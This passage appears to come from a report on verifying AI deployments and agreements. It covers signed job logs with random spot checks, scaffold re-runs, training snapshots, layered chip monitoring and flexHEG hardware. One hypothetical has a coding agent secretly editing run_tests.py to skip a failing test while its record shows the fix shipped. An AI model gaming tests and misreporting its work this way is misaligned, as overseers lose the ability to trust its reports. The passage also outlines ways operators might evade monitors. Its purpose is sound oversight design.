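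The operator has to sign its account of the jobs before it knows which ones the inspector will pick, so it can't invent one afterward. If it secretly used another model for 1% of jobs, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The inspector would still need to tell whether a mismatch came from a substitute model or from the small numerical differences between runs of the same model.

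The repeat could run the scaffold on the model's recorded replies, since ordinary code usually does the same thing when it gets the same inputs. Suppose the agent secretly edited run_tests.py to skip a slow test that would have failed. The repeat would use the declared version, so the test would fail and the fix would not go out, but the tap's record would show that the fix did go out. If the agent had declared the edit, the results would match, and the inspector would have to judge the new script.

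In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method for checking training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check the developer's account of how it produced them. This could test an agent's claim about how it updated its own model, but the snapshots depend on the chips' firmware. Network taps don't depend on it and are ordinary equipment, but a tap can't monitor a machine on another cable. For large AI clusters, engineers would also need taps that keep up with the traffic without exposing the weights.

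In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of checks for international agreements. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. If a government used a leaked key to falsify the chips' reports, it would still have to deceive the monitoring devices and keep its staff quiet. The scheme is for installations with thousands of advanced chips. It might reveal an undeclared training run or a change of model, but it would be poorly suited to finding an edited script on one server. Baker and colleagues said many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

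Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or *flexHEG*, would put an auditable processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The added processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules, such as running only models with an approved hash. This still relies on hardware to report accurately, but the design assumes that the owner may physically tamper with it. FlexHEG was still a design when its proponents described it in 2025. It could detect a change to the weights as they entered the chip. But the coding agent's scaffold runs on an ordinary processor outside the enclosure, so flexHEG would not detect the edit to run_tests.py unless the rules also required the agent to submit its scripts.
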